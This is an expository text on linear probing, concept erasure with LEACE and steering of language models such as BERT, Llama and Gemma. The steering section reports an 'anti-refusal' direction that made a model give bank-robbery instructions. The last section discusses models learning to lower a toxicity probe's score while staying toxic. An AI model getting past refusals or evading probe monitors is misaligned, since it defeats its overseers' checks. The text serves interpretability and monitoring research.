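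Elazar and colleagues introduced such a test, amnesic probing, in 2021. They removed a concept from BERT's vectors at one layer using null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction. They then ran the later layers and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting hidden words. For comparison, they also removed random directions.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment for parts of speech. Twenty rounds of null-space projection removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Removing so many dimensions could harm BERT in ways unrelated to grammar.

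The LDA example with two correlated coordinates shows why one round of deletion isn't enough. The class means are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and LDA's weights point along (1, −0.8). Deleting that direction from every vector leaves the class means 1.25 apart, and a new probe still reaches 68% accuracy.

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear erasure is complete exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. Complete erasure means that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as that of logistic regression. One half of the proof is short. Replacing every vector with its class mean can only lower a linear predictor's expected loss or leave it unchanged. If the class means are equal, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, so no predictor can beat a constant guess on them. A linear predictor's loss on the original vectors is at least as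 high, so it can't beat a constant guess there either.

LEACE is the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that makes the class means equal. For two classes, their general formula reduces to

r(x) = x − (m₁ − m₀) × (w·x − w·m) / (w·(m₁ − m₀))

where w holds the LDA weights and m is the mean of all the vectors. LEACE therefore moves each vector along the mean difference until its LDA score equals the average score. In the example, (x₁, x₂) becomes (1 + 0.8x₂, x₂), so a sentence at (1.3, 1.5) moves to (2.2, 1.5) and both class means move to (1, 0). Setting the first coordinate to 1 for every sentence would also make the means equal, but the mean squared change would be 2 instead of 1.36.

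When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech from BERT's representations, it removed only 17 dimensions. Erasure with LEACE had little effect on word prediction up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Null-space projection, another erasure method, had its largest effect at layer 6. Probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the one where it most affects the output.

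They also erased parts of speech at every layer of larger language models. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text. SAL is an older erasure method that ignores correlations between coordinates.

| What they removed | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
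| Parts of speech, with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| For comparison: predicting from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The comparison with random directions supports this, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. After LEACE erasure, Pythia did worse than a predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only its part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies, so part of the drop in performance probably comes from vectors that the later layers can't process properly.

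Erasure can also damage features that only correlate with the concept. In the earlier example where 90% of profane sentences were angry, the mean difference was (2, 3.2), with swearing on the first coordinate and anger on the second. LEACE moves a typical angry profane sentence from (1, 2) to about (−0.07, 0.29), which also removes most of its anger. If the model then writes a calmer reply, the cause could be the loss of either swearing or anger. Training the eraser on a crossed design would avoid this.

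In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on chest X-rays by erasing information about whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information was still there, but the linear probe couldn't use it. He and colleagues then made the means equal separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, and the linear probe's AUROC recovered to 0.865. This method requires labels for both the tube and the collapsed lung.

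If erasure has no effect on the output, the model may still use the concept. Suppose half of the sentences are neutral, with embeddings at (0, 0), and the other half are profane, with a quarter of the total being expletives at (2, 0) and a quarter insults at (0, 2). LEACE moves neutral sentences to (0.5, 0.5), expletives to (1.5, −0.5) and insults to (−0.5, 1.5). Profane and neutral sentences now have the same mean, so logistic regression does no better than chance. But the model's later layers could still distinguish them, because those layers are nonlinear and the two coordinates are equal for neutral sentences but differ by 2 for profane ones.

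### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a concept's direction to a model's vectors while it writes. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this for 512 concepts in a study in *Science*, including a fear of buttons and the persona of a conspiracy theorist, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* (2026). To find the representation of a conspiracy theorist, they trained their nonlinear predictor on 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. When they strengthened this representation and asked a model about the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth, the model answered like a conspiracy theorist. Strengthening a concept they called "anti-refusal" made a model give instructions for robbing a bank.

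These results show that the directions can change what a model writes, but not that the model normally uses them. Suppose a later layer responds to a coordinate only when it is above 5, but the coordinate never exceeds 1 on ordinary text. Adding 10 to the coordinate will change the output, even though the coordinate normally has no effect. A change in output is better evidence of normal use if the coordinate stays within the range found in real sentences.

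An accurate probe's weights can still be a poor direction for steering, as Marks and Tegmark's truth experiments showed. EleutherAI's *diff in means* gives a theoretical argument that the difference between the class means is the best direction in the worst case.

In LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso steer along the probe's weights but make the smallest change that satisfies the probe. If a vector x has a toxicity probability above a limit p, they add

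w × (log(p/(1 − p)) − w·x) / (w·w)

and otherwise leave it alone. A vector with a score of 2 has a toxicity probability of 88%, and its score has to drop by about 6.6 to bring that down to 1%. After the change, the probe's probability is exactly at the limit.

Lowering the limit reliably reduced the share of toxic output in all three models they tested, but even extreme settings didn't eliminate it. Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to how well steering worked. The probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment, yet Cheng and Amo Alonso could steer sentiment over a wider range. They conclude that linear edits may not control a concept exactly even when it is linearly decodable.

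Steering can also fail on new kinds of text. Using a probe for English and Spanish to steer a small Gemma model made it continue English prompts in Spanish. A language classifier rated the probability that its output was Spanish at 0.91 on average for text like the probe's training data, but only 0.61 for parliamentary speeches and 0.29 for computer code. Llama's average was at least 0.89 on all three.

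Erasure and steering are more convincing together, particularly if they test a specific prediction. For example, a researcher could mask the last word of "he's a fucking idiot" and record the probability that BERT gives to insults. If BERT uses its representation of profanity here, erasing it from the other tokens' vectors should lower that probability towards its value for "he's a complete idiot". Steering the second sentence towards profanity by an ordinary amount should raise the probability of an insult. Random edits of the same size should have neither effect, and predictions about unrelated words should stay about the same. Even these results would apply only to the layer and behaviour tested.

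### What a failed probe shows

A probe score near 50% is weak evidence that the concept is missing, because a probe trained on few examples may not have found the right direction. In the earlier example where ten directions had a variance of 25, a probe with unlimited data would be 98% accurate. With ten sentences per class, the same formula gives 58%. A test on 100 sentences usually can't distinguish that accuracy from guessing.

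The researcher may also have read the wrong layer or the wrong token, such as a decoder's first.

The concept may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A study by He and colleagues created this situation deliberately, using LEACE to remove linearly readable information about facial attributes from vectors of face photographs. It covered 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. On new photographs, linear probes for the erased attributes had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Someone who used only linear probes would have concluded that almost nothing was left. Schröder and colleagues' results suggest that such large gaps are uncommon in ordinary text vectors, from which no one has removed the linearly readable information.

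A linear probe can have trouble detecting a concept even when the model represents it as a direction. If there are more concepts than coordinates, their directions can't all be at right angles, so the other concepts in a sentence interfere with the probe's score. Kutluozen and colleagues cite work showing that this interference can make a linear probe fail, and conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation.

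Schröder and colleagues tried to detect African American English in tweets. With OpenAI's embedding models, they did no better than guessing, whether they used a linear classifier or a neural network. With several other models, the linear classifier scored above 0.9. They suggest that the last layer of the OpenAI models may not retain information about dialect. This is plausible, because the same tweets and labels were good enough for other models. But training failed to converge for many models on this dataset, so the optimiser may have contributed to the poor results.

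A negative result is more convincing if the same kind of probe, trained on the same number of examples, can detect a concept known to be readable, such as sentiment. If it can, the procedure is probably sound. The researcher can then try other layers, other ways of combining tokens, a small neural network in place of the linear probe, and a larger training set. If none of these helps, the conclusion still applies only to the probes and layers tested, and it should include the upper limit of the confidence interval for accuracy.

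### Probes as detectors

A detector needs to predict well on the text it will process, and it can do this without explaining anything about the model. A moderator who wants to find profane messages in game chat doesn't need to know whether the model uses the probe's direction or how much of the variance profanity accounts for.

By this standard, simple probes can do very well. In Beaglehole and colleagues' tests on HaluEval, logistic regression on one layer of the Llama model was 92.8% accurate, while GPT-4o, a much stronger model, was 65.2% accurate when prompted to judge the same answers. The probe had the advantage of being trained on about 12,000 labelled examples from the same benchmark. On FAVA, another hallucination benchmark, logistic regression reached only 57.8%, linear detectors that combined all the layers reached up to 66.1%, and GPT-4o reached 66.9%.

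The explanation matters when someone acts on it, for instance by telling users that their messages broke a rule against profanity although the probe was reacting to anger. It also matters when developers use the probe to train the model, because the model might learn to lower the probe's score without changing its behaviour.

Wehner and Fritz tried this by fine-tuning their Gemma model on toxic comments with a penalty on the probe's toxicity score. With the penalty, 35% of replies were toxic, compared with 38% without it. With 100 test prompts and one training run, that difference could easily be due to chance. The probe used in the penalty had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 when the model was trained without the penalty. New probes trained on the fine-tuned model reached 0.973, so toxicity was still linearly decodable along slightly different directions. Anyone who fine-tunes a monitored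 model should therefore label some of its new outputs and retrain the probe on them.
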